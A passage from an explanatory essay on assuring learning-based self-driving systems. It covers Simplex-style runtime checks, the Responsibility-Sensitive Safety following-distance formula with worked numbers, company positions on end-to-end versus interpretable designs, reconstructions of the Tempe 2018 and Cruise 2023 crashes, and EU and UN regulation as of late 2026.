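The check did not require anyone to know why the planner ignored her. It also had to judge only one trajectory at a time, whereas bound propagation has to cover a whole set of inputs in advance, which is infeasible for the largest driving networks. For this reason, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using runtime checks alongside testing and proof. In its scheme, tests before release help engineers set the check's thresholds, and proofs provide the safety limits that the check enforces.

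Retraining the planner doesn't change the check, so proofs about the check remain valid. A worse planner would trigger the fallback more often, though.

### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered this arrangement for control systems and called it Simplex. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, describes it as an unverified high-performance controller paired with a backup simple enough to verify. A monitor gives control to the backup when the system approaches an unsafe state.

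The monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent a crash. If it waited until the pedestrian was 8 metres away, the car could not stop in time, because it needs 10.8 metres even without a margin. Designers therefore work out the set of states from which the backup can keep the car safe. If the car starts inside this set and the monitor accepts only trajectories that keep it there, the backup always has a safe option.

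The backup also needs a way to detect the obstacle. An earlier design called Perception Simplex adds a second obstacle detector, which uses laser-scanner measurements and geometry instead of a neural network. Its developers proved that this detector will find an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle is at least kx + c tall, where k and c depend on the scanner and the detector's settings. With invented values of 0.02 for k and 0.2 metres for c, it would detect any obstacle at least 0.6 metres tall up to 20 metres away. A car with the brakes in our example can stop within 20 metres from about 46 km/h, so it could drive no faster than that if it had to stop for every obstacle of that height.

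Perception Simplex can be very cautious. Its safety layer detects obstacles but doesn't identify what they are or which lane they are in, and its only response is to stop the car.

Synergistic Simplex adds two exchanges of information between the neural network and the safety layer. First, the safety layer sends the planner the limit that its trajectory broke, so the planner can generate another before the fallback takes over. Second, the safety layer uses the network's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores those further away.

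Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from using unverified information like this. Bansal and colleagues allow it only if the lane detector and the network's obstacle detector are independent, meaning that neither uses the other's output. They prove that, if this condition and the design's other assumptions hold, a failure of the network's obstacle detection alone cannot cause a collision.

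The proof does not cover the case where both detectors fail at once. Suppose a lane error leads to a dangerous command 10% of the time, a missed obstacle leads to one 50% of the time, and a lane error also misleads the safety layer 20% of the time. If both detectors fail, the paper's formulas give a 55% chance of a dangerous command for the network alone, 10% with Perception Simplex and 19% with the new design. In the network the researchers tested, the lane and obstacle outputs come from one jointly trained model. Low sun could plausibly affect both outputs, even though neither feeds into the other.

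The researchers tested the lane exchange in the CARLA simulator with TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving network. To simulate the network missing an obstacle, they recorded its actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each system ten times in each situation.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
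| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane exchange only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Both safety designs prevented every collision, and the lane information removed most of the needless stops. Among cars that completed the route, those with a safety layer took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 seconds without one. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car did not complete the route with either design, because the researchers ended a run after an emergency stop.

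They could not test the other exchange on TransFuser++, which cannot accept a limit and replan. In nuPlan, using a planner that can, the car completed 29 of 39 routes. No single system has used both exchanges.

The CARLA tests took place in clear daylight without other traffic. The guarantee assumes that the sensors work, the lane estimates are correct, and obstacles either stand still or move away from the car. It does not cover a pedestrian walking into the car's lane.

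### The safe following distance

A car that follows another in traffic needs a rule that allows for both cars moving. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of such rules, comes from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from five pieces of common sense:

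1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash if this is possible without causing another.

They turn the first of these into a minimum distance between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car:

d = v_r ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

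Here v_r is the rear car's speed and v_f the front car's. The response time ρ is how long the rear car takes to start braking after the front car does. During that time, the rear car may accelerate at a rate of at most a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared.

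| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_r ρ | Travelled by the rear car at its current speed before it brakes | 20 × 0.5 = 10 m |
| aρ²/2 | Added if it speeds up during that time | 2 × 0.25 / 2 = 0.25 m |
| (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) | Needed to stop from its new speed of 21 m/s | 441 / 8 = 55.125 m |
| v_f²/(2B) | Travelled by the front car while it stops | 400 / 16 = 25 m |

The first three distances add up to 65.375 metres. Subtracting 25 gives a safe distance of about 40.4 metres. If a learned planner proposes to follow at 34 metres, the check rejects the trajectory.

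The proof that this distance is enough has two steps. First, because the front car brakes harder than the rear car, the gap between them is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped. Second, the formula ensures that a gap remains when both have stopped.

The second step extends this to a whole journey. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. The rear car then has ρ seconds to respond, after which it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. It must not set off again while the situation is dangerous. The situation always becomes dangerous before a rear-end collision, and when it first does, the rear car still has just enough room to stop. The car therefore avoids a collision during that dangerous period, and the same argument applies to each later one.

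*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems, to confirm the result for cars moving along a lane. The paper also translated its model into Python in a way that preserves the proof.

A car can apply the rule to every other vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions to allow this. They don't require a car to speed up when someone approaches quickly from behind, because it might then have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

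### Wrong assumptions and missed objects

The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops after 20 metres instead of 25, and a car following 40.4 metres behind could hit it at about 6.3 metres per second, or 23 km/h.

Engineers could choose a larger B, but the car would then have to leave more space. With an infinite B, which assumes the front car can stop instantly, the safe distance rises to 65.4 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that traffic could not flow normally. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) therefore argues for "reasonable and foreseeable" assumptions about other drivers, adjusted to local norms. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. Engineers cannot derive these values from a proof, because they depend on how much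 risk people will accept to keep traffic moving.

The check also needs correct measurements. If it overestimates the front car's speed by 1 metre per second, it calculates a safe distance that is 2.6 metres too short. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) examines such errors and warns that changing conditions can create danger even when every car has followed the rules. For example, a gap that is safe on a dry road may be too short once the rear car reaches ice.

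A missed object is a bigger problem. If the runtime check takes its list of objects from the planner's perception network and that network misses a pedestrian, the check accepts a trajectory that would hit them.

A check with its own detector helps only if that detector doesn't miss the same objects as the planner. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous trajectory once every 10,000 hours and the check misses 1% of dangerous trajectories. If their failures are independent, a dangerous trajectory gets through once every million hours. But if half of the planner's dangerous trajectories come from objects that neither the planner nor the check can detect, one gets through about every 20,000 hours. A company that reports only the check's average miss rate could therefore overstate the protection by a factor of 50.

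The fallback can cause a crash. Suppose a self-driving car brakes at 8 metres per second squared from 20 metres per second because its check wrongly flags a plastic bag as an obstacle. A human driver is 25 metres behind at the same speed, needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. She hits the stopped car at about 12.6 metres per second (46 km/h). Under RSS, she would be responsible for following too closely, but she would not have crashed if the car had driven on.

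Even rare false alarms add up because the check runs so often. At ten trajectories a second, a check that wrongly rejects one in a million would stop the car needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. If engineers make the check less sensitive, it will miss more real dangers.

Some research designs also have a better fallback than a real car could have. In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), a monitor compares a vision-language-action model's trajectory with the current navigation command. If they conflict, a rule-based planner takes over, and it gets the exact positions of other road users from the simulator. The paper's results can't show how well a fallback would work with a real car's sensors.

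A car can also pass every check and fail to reach its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing checks mostly deal with immediate dangers such as collisions. Its framework instead tests whether a command leaves the rest of the trip possible. RSS doesn't guarantee that the car will never crash. A car surrounded by other vehicles on a motorway can't stop one of them from steering into it, so the rules aim only to make sure that the self-driving car doesn't cause the crash.

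### Readable data at the interface

The RSS formula needs the distance to the car ahead and the speeds of both cars. A check cannot read these values from an unlabelled vector, so some part of the system, such as the planner's network or a separate detector, must identify the car ahead and measure its distance and speed. The planner must also output a trajectory, or controls from which the check can calculate one.

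The check's decisions can therefore be interpreted even if the planner is a black box. An engineer can read in the log that the check rejected a trajectory because the gap was 34 metres and the minimum was 40.4. This explanation is faithful because the check's decision depends on exactly those numbers, but it doesn't explain why the planner proposed driving so close.

Engineers need to investigate these rejections even when nothing went wrong, because a safe stop can hide a planner's mistake, as it did with the cyclist in the CW-Net tests.

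### Waymo, Aurora and Torc

Self-driving companies disagree about how much readable structure their systems need. Waymo trains its network end to end, and its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes three main parts. One combines camera, laser and radar data for fast reactions. Another, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. The third, a world decoder, uses the output of both to predict what others will do and generate trajectories. The network uses learned vectors internally, but it also produces readable outputs (named objects and road elements), which Waymo says help it validate the car's decisions while it drives.

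A separate onboard layer then checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. In August 2026, Waymo called this layer "non-negotiable" for operating safely at level 4 and warned that pure end-to-end networks can fail in ways that are hard to understand.

Waymo also describes the layer as "AI-based", with techniques that include reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. This departs from the Simplex idea of a monitor simple enough to verify. If a trajectory's approval can depend on a learned component, engineers have to verify that component too, and they face the same difficulties as with the planner. Fixed limits may override the learned checks, which would make the layer easier to trust, but Waymo doesn't explain how it combines the two. The world decoder produces the trajectories and also signals for validating them, so one error might affect both.

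Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios points out that the strict standards Waymo favours also suit a company with years of testing and driving data, and would be harder for newer rivals to meet. Waymo therefore has a commercial reason to argue for them.

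Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, makes a similar case. In *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, Urmson (2024) predicts that developers of pure end-to-end systems will have to keep patching them. For example, a network that imitates people might learn to roll through stop signs, and engineers would then add code to make it stop. Aurora instead builds in traffic rules from the start as invariants, or conditions that must always hold. Its truck learns from expert drivers how to judge a gap when changing lanes, but an invariant requires it to stop at red lights. That invariant works only if the truck recognises the red light.

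Urmson's colleague Bagnell (2024), in *AI Transparency*, gives the example of a truck that fails to move at a green light. Engineers can check whether it missed the signal, misread its colour, wrongly predicted that another driver would run a red light, or made a bad decision from correct information. With a pure end-to-end network, he argues, they could only collect more data, retrain the network and hope that this fixed the problem.

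Bagnell adds that such predictions need exponentially less test data. With 4 states of a traffic light, 50 patterns of traffic and 20 kinds of weather, testing every combination would take 4,000 cases, while testing the three separately takes 74. This reduction depends on the three not interacting, but a lorry may hide the light or low sun may wash out its colour. Engineers would also have to test those combinations and the complete truck. Bagnell also accepts that people cannot trace a learned model's reasons indefinitely.

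Torc, a self-driving truck company owned by Daimler Truck, calls its design a "glass box". The design has separate perception, prediction and planning modules, which Torc trains together and surrounds with fixed rules. Torc says that engineers can inspect each module's output, and can change one part and then retest the whole system. Torc and Aurora are both selling the approach they recommend. Bagnell gives no results from the pure end-to-end systems that he says Aurora built and tested.

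### Tesla, Wayve and Waabi

Tesla used to have a modular system. According to Understanding AI, the company's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told a conference that this system had been much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* repeats his example of a car that must decide whether to drive around a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. Engineers would struggle to write down how much risk is worth taking to avoid a given discomfort, whereas a network can learn the trade-off from people's driving. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, by qwagrox, quotes a post in which Elluswamy also argues that the interfaces between perception, prediction and planning are "ill-defined".

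Tesla has tools for inspecting its network. According to Teslarati, one reconstructs the scene around the car in three dimensions, and a learned simulator lets engineers test new versions. The reconstruction is only a post-hoc explanation if the planner doesn't use it. These accounts don't establish whether a separate component checks Tesla's trajectories. Understanding AI notes that optimism about Tesla's self-driving project has raised its share price, so the company has a financial interest in the argument.

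Wayve, a London company, licenses its system to carmakers. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues that one large network can outperform hand-coded modules and adapt to a new city or vehicle within weeks. That would help Wayve, which wants to sell to every carmaker. Shirouzu reported for Reuters in July 2026 that Wayve has raised $2.8 billion.

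Wayve objects that nobody can write coded safety rules for every unusual situation. Its vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, told Shirouzu that such rules become "brittle" in unexpected situations, while human drivers stay safe by becoming more cautious. This criticism is fair for rules that tell a car how to handle each kind of scene, but it applies less to a rule like the safe following distance. That distance is the same whether the vehicle ahead is a van or a circus lorry, as long as the car detects it.

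Wayve's system isn't entirely opaque either. Shirouzu reports that it produces a "safety map" of the traffic and identifies safe paths. Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in the company's diagram but no details of how it works. *Driving Change* (Fabris, 2025), a presentation for Wayve, lists a language model called LINGO for explanations and a model called GAIA for generating synthetic data. LINGO's sentences would need the same tests of faithfulness as any other written explanation. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick to publish methods for validating AI drivers.

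Published descriptions of Waabi's self-driving truck system differ. Axios groups the company with Tesla and Wayve as a developer of networks that turn sensor data directly into steering commands, but the launch text in Self Drive News' *Waabi Driver Unveiled* describes a modular system with interpretable intermediate outputs. Waabi's chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, told Autonomous Vehicle International that neither the traditional approach nor a "black box" was suitable for commercial use. She objects to hand-designed planners because they make simple decisions and handle uncertainty badly.

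Waabi's *Redefining safety* claims that the company's end-to-end trained system is "fully interpretable" and that Waabi can see exactly why the system made a decision. This is a much stronger claim than Bagnell's. Readable intermediate outputs would support part of it, but UniAD and concept leakage show that a decision can depend on more than the labels on those outputs suggest. Waabi also describes backup hardware and software that bring the truck to a minimal-risk state after a fault.

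Waabi relies heavily on simulation for validation. It recreates real drives in its simulator and measures how much the truck's simulated trajectory differs from the real one, according to Tech Brew (2025). Urtasun said simulation would be a very big part of the evidence for removing the safety driver. Waabi therefore gains commercially if regulators accept simulated tests in place of long road trials.

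### Claims without outside tests

Marketing accounts for part of the difference between the two sides. Understanding AI suspects that both sides exaggerate the difference, and that Wayve and Tesla play down their modules because investors like the idea of a single network. All six companies use learned models extensively, and Waymo, Torc and Waabi say they train theirs end to end while keeping readable outputs.

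None of the companies' descriptions includes how often a runtime check rejects a trajectory, how many of those rejections were necessary, or how often the planner and the check fail together. Waymo's crash record doesn't provide these figures either, because it covers the service as a whole. An outside assessor could learn more by running the same planner with and without its check in a trusted simulator, then removing objects from the planner's perception to see whether the check still detects them. FreightWaves' *Waabi CEO sees success in simulation* reports that Waabi is offering regulators access to its simulator, which might allow such a test.

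Even customers may find it hard to judge a system. Nissan plans to use Wayve's technology in a van in Japan by March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called the system the "most advanced" but told Shirouzu that it was difficult to see how it made decisions. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at Warwick, expects end-to-end systems to be quicker to develop but would not call either approach safer. His university works with Wayve, so he isn't fully independent, but his caution fits the lack of published comparisons.

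## Why higher automation levels raise the demand for interpretability

Carmakers can buy a driving system, and drivers can use it, without knowing how it makes decisions. How much this matters depends on who has to deal with the system's mistakes, which changes with the automation level.

| Level | Who has to understand the system | What they need to know | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver | Where the system is likely to make a mistake | Before the hazard appears |
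| 3 | The driver, after a takeover request | That she must drive, and what is ahead | Several seconds |
| 4 | Engineers and safety assessors | What the system responds to and where it fails | Weeks or months before release |
| 4 | Investigators | What the system did and why | Weeks or months after a crash |

### The driver at levels 2 and 3

If a level 2 system misses the pedestrian in the van example, the driver has to brake from 9 metres per second with the pedestrian 18 metres away. Attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to a hazard they expect, and about 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night, according to a crash analysis that the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

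A driver who responds in 1.1 seconds travels 9.9 metres before she brakes. The car needs another 10.8 metres to stop, for a total of 20.7 metres, so it hits the pedestrian at about 19 km/h.

A driver who waits for the system to fail therefore reacts too late. She has to know beforehand that the system is bad at detecting people behind vans, and slow down as she approaches one. Explanations she saw on earlier drives might teach her this, but a message at the moment of failure can't. In the CW-Net study, for example, explanations made people less likely to believe a false account of why the car had stopped.

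At level 3, the driver may be reading a book when the system asks her to take over. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and roadworks close its lane 200 metres ahead. She has ten seconds to look up, find the closure, choose a gap in the next lane and steer into it. She doesn't need to know how the network recognised the traffic cones, and reading an explanation would leave her less time to change lanes.

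The driver has to take over well, not just quickly. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) therefore evaluates reaction time together with subjective and objective measures of quality. A driver who grabs the wheel within a second and steers into an occupied lane has a good reaction time, but the takeover fails.

A takeover request can help only if the system detects that it needs one. If the system misses a pedestrian, that pedestrian won't trigger a request. At level 3 the driver may not be looking at the road, so a level 3 car, like a level 4 car, can't depend on a driver to catch this kind of mistake.

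### Whether explanations help drivers or overload them

Experiments suggest that drivers benefit from some explanations but find too many tiring. *Explainability in Automated Driving* (Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Kim and colleagues that people prefer explanations only in critical situations, because constant explanations add to their mental load. It also cites Avetisyan and colleagues (2025), who compared explanations with different content. Explanations of what a detected object meant for the car's behaviour produced the most trust in the situation but also increased mental workload.

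More trust is useful only if the system is reliable. If an explanation leads a level 2 driver to trust a system that misses pedestrians, she will watch the road less carefully and be less safe.

Rakotonirainy and colleagues argue that the value of an explanation depends on what the driver has already noticed. When the car slows for a pedestrian, the message "slowing for pedestrian" could be vital if the driver hasn't noticed the pedestrian, but it is redundant and may distract her if she is already looking at them. They propose tracking the driver's gaze and explaining only what she has missed.

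The researchers have not yet shown that this works, and a test with passengers is still to come. Their study analyses what 37 experienced drivers, including driving instructors, said about their driving, and its first finding is that their explanations vary with the situation. The paper also describes people in level 3 to 5 vehicles as supervisors, although on the SAE scale only drivers up to level 2 have to supervise.

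At level 4, there is no driver to inform. Remote staff may advise the car, but they usually need seconds to connect and understand the scene. The people who most need to understand the system are engineers and assessors before release, and investigators after a crash. Two crashes show what investigators can learn when a system records readable data.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had designed the car to drive itself along a mapped route, but an operator at the wheel had to supervise it, much like a level 2 driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records. Radar detected the woman first, and the later detections came from the laser scanner.

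| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
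| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but each time it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. If she was walking at 1.4 metres per second, two positions recorded half a second apart would be 0.7 metres apart, enough to predict that she would cross the car's lane. After each change, the system had only one position, so it could not calculate her speed and often predicted that she would stand still.

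When a classification lasted long enough for the system to form a new prediction, the system assumed the object would move as others of its class normally do. Vehicles and bicycles normally follow their lane, so it predicted that she would too. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

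The car had enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 74 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. It needed about 42 metres to stop within its own limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake.

The system predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop within those limits. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent emergency stops for false alarms. The system relied on the operator to step in, but it did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been looking down, where her phone was streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before the crash. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

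These records let Uber's engineers correct specific faults. They made the system keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and they removed the one-second pause. Uber then ran the crash data through its new software and told the NTSB that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. No one has independently confirmed this result, and it doesn't show how much each correction helped because the new software also contained other changes.

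### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then drove on for about 6 metres with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the cause and later published the analysis.

Exponent replayed the car's perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame. The car had tracked the pedestrian correctly until the Nissan hit her. Just before the second impact, the laser scanners used to locate collisions detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The collision detector therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

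A front impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car's rules required it to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it set off again about 0.05 seconds after stopping. It stopped for good only after a wheel slipped against the pedestrian's legs and the software registered a fault.

The records also ruled out a classification problem like the one in Tempe as the cause. The car's classification of the pedestrian had become intermittent, but Cruise's collision rules treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a pedestrian, so the lost classification did not affect what the car did after the impact.

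Other decisions remained harder to explain. Cruise used a neural network to predict how people and vehicles would move, and the published analysis includes some of its predictions but not the reasons for them. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, writes that the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, before the Nissan hit her. The network had correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time, but Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

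Koopman worked only from the published reports and reached a harsher verdict than Exponent. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Koopman emphasised that the car could have avoided her completely by braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. Both can be right, because Exponent's 0.78-second figure allows no time for the software to react. Koopman also used the records to show that the car had an earlier warning. About 4.8 seconds before impact, it predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but its planner checked only for conflicts with the car's own path.

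Outsiders could argue about the crash in this detail because the car had recorded readable quantities and Cruise had published them. They still could not check everything, because Exponent relied on data Cruise supplied and the public version of its report has many passages blacked out. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) adds that the law firm behind the accompanying report worked for both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

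### What a pure end-to-end system would have left to read

If pure end-to-end networks had been driving in Tempe and San Francisco, investigators would still have had the camera images, laser measurements, speeds and control commands, but not the list of classifications, the predicted paths or the entry for a side impact.

They could have altered the recordings and run them through the network again. If they had erased the bicycle from the Tempe recording and the network had then braked for the woman, that would have been good evidence that the bicycle mattered in that scene. But they would have had to think of the bicycle first, and one altered scene would not show whether the network had the same problem with prams or shopping trolleys. The rule that reset the tracking history, by contrast, applied to every object on every street.

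A jointly trained system such as UniAD would have left a log more like Uber's, but investigators would have had to check whether its planner used the objects and paths in the log.

However, a pure end-to-end network might not have had these faults. Engineers wrote the rule that discarded tracking history, designed the choice between front and side impacts, and gave the car a map with a mislabelled lane. This readable structure made the faults easy to find, but it also helped cause them. Tesla and Wayve could fairly cite both crashes as examples of the brittle interfaces and rules they want to avoid. A trained network would have other faults, and two crashes are too few to tell which kind is more common.

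### The argument from automation level

The case for more interpretability at higher levels has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No human will correct the system's mistake in time.
2. Before launch, crash data are too thin to show that serious mistakes are rare.
3. Inspecting the system's internal quantities supplies some of the missing evidence.
4. A system at a higher level therefore needs some interpretability.

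The first premise holds for level 4, and for mistakes that a level 3 system doesn't detect. Koopman reports that in San Francisco, remote staff connected within about five seconds, but by then the car was already dragging the pedestrian. However, the premise covers only humans, and an independent runtime check might still catch the mistake. A developer with a good check needs to understand less about how the planner works, although the check still needs readable inputs.

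The premise also overstates the contrast with level 2. The operator in Tempe was responsible for catching mistakes but missed this one. If supervising drivers often fail this way, level 2 systems need more inspection than their official level suggests.

Cruise's figures support the second premise. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision with the same fault and a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, a fleet would have to drive 30 to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one such collision. No company could realistically drive that far before launch. The premise weakens as a service builds up a driving record, as Waymo's has, but each major software change restores some of its force.

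Tempe is good evidence for the third premise. The system could lose an object's tracking history on any drive, so engineers could have counted how often this happened, even on days without a crash. Crash counts did not reveal this problem. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car.

But the classifications and predicted paths were available before the Tempe crash and did not prevent it. Engineers can use readable data as evidence only if they know what to look for and act on what they find. The data can also be wrong, as they were in the entry for a side impact.

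Developers should therefore be able to read the quantities their safety case depends on, such as the objects a system has detected and their predicted paths. The argument doesn't show that people must be able to follow every step inside the network, or that only one design can provide the evidence.

### Human drivers have no readable weights either

An examiner watches a learner drive for less than an hour, and the state then lets her drive for decades. Nobody checks how her brain makes decisions, and her own explanation of why she braked may be wrong. If good behaviour is enough for a person, it seems unfair to demand more of a self-driving system, especially one that can take millions of simulated driving tests first.

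The examiner already knows a lot about people, though. The learner has spent years recognising pedestrians before she starts to drive, so if she stops for one beside a white van, the examiner can safely assume she would also stop for one beside a blue van. Nobody has comparable grounds for assuming this about a new network, so a short test provides less evidence about how it will drive.

A software fault also affects every car that runs the software. Cruise's recall covered 950 copies of its driving system, and the company estimated that all of them had the fault. If each car drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 47.5 million miles a year. At Cruise's estimated rates, it would have such a collision from about once every two years to about five times a year. A person with the same weakness who drove 12,000 miles a year would have one at most once in about 830 years.

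Cars that run the same software can repeat the same mistakes, but this alone does not make a fleet more dangerous than human drivers. If self-driving cars and people crash equally often per mile, they cause the same number of crashes on average over the same distance. Shared software also allows one update to correct every car. But a bad update can make every car worse on the same day, before there are any new crash data, whereas human drivers do not all change at once.

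### Outcomes matter more than reasons

Pedestrians care more about whether a car stops for them than whether its driving system is interpretable. If a network that nobody understands would prevent thousands of deaths, delaying it until researchers can explain it would allow those deaths to happen. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism is still unclear, because trials have shown that they work.

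This objection works against anyone who would prefer a readable system with a worse safety record. It doesn't help much with the decision to launch, because the outcomes are not yet known. A drug's chemical composition also stays the same during its trial, whereas a company may retrain its driving network several times while collecting data on the first version. Outcome data should count for more than an explanation when they are plentiful and still apply, but otherwise engineers need other reasons to expect that the car will drive safely.

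### Explanations can create false confidence

Explanations could also make matters worse. An assessor who sees a pedestrian highlighted on a heat map may approve a network that ignored the pedestrian when choosing its action. Engineers may also run fewer tests on a system they believe they understand, whereas a black box at least makes its users cautious. The driving model ORION shows that this worry is justified, because its verbal explanations matched its actions but had little influence on them.

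It is best to trust an explanation only after testing it, for instance by removing the cause it names and checking whether the system's decision changes. If a developer can't test an explanation, an assessor has good reason to disregard it. This is only partly reassuring, because testing takes time and skill that a small regulator may not have, and a driver can't do it on the road.

### Accountability after a crash

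Responsibility for a crash tends to move from the driver to the company as the automation level rises, but the level alone does not determine who is responsible. In the Tempe case, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors had earlier decided not to charge Uber. The NTSB found that the operator was distracted and that Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars, rarely checked on the remaining one, and had an inadequate safety culture.

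In San Francisco, Cruise was damaged most by questions about what it had disclosed. According to the law firm's published report, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian before the company briefed officials the next day. Staff planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it clearly, and nobody mentioned the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. The records were readable, but the regulator could not use them until someone shared and explained them.

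European Union Directive 2024/2853 may make it easier to sue a manufacturer over a black-box system. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The court must presume a product is defective if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption, which gives it a reason to build systems whose decisions it can explain.

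### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU approves automated driving systems under Regulation 2022/1426. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) examines how the regulation deals with systems that regulators cannot fully inspect. It starts from three kinds of opacity described by the sociologist Jenna Burrell: companies keep their systems secret, most people lack the skills to read code, and machine learning works in ways that don't match human reasoning. The paper adds a fourth, behaviour that emerges only when a vehicle interacts with an open street.

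According to Eriksson, the regulation limits where a system may drive and tests how the whole vehicle behaves in chosen scenarios, instead of examining how its components work. It then relies on road testing and on monitoring once the vehicle is on the market. He concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty about safety, and that the public becomes part of a continuing experiment. "Experiment" is a loaded word for monitoring, which regulators also require for medicines. But his analysis fits the second premise, because regulators, too, must approve vehicles before they have enough outcome data.

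The EU AI Act adds little directly, because it exempts vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval laws from most of its requirements for high-risk AI. Instead, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules for AI safety components. The requirements include technical documentation, automatic logs and enough transparency for the organisation using a system to interpret its output. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but this right applies to a separate list of uses, such as recruitment and credit, that does not include a car's braking decisions.

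On 24 June 2026, a UN forum voted for rules on automated driving in two forms. One is a UN Regulation, under which participating countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It was still listed as a draft, provisionally numbered 185, in a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), although many headlines had described both forms as adopted. It will become law for participating countries after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. Individual countries can also opt out.

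The other is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a parallel text. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that countries can write it into their own law. Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its standards in the coming years.

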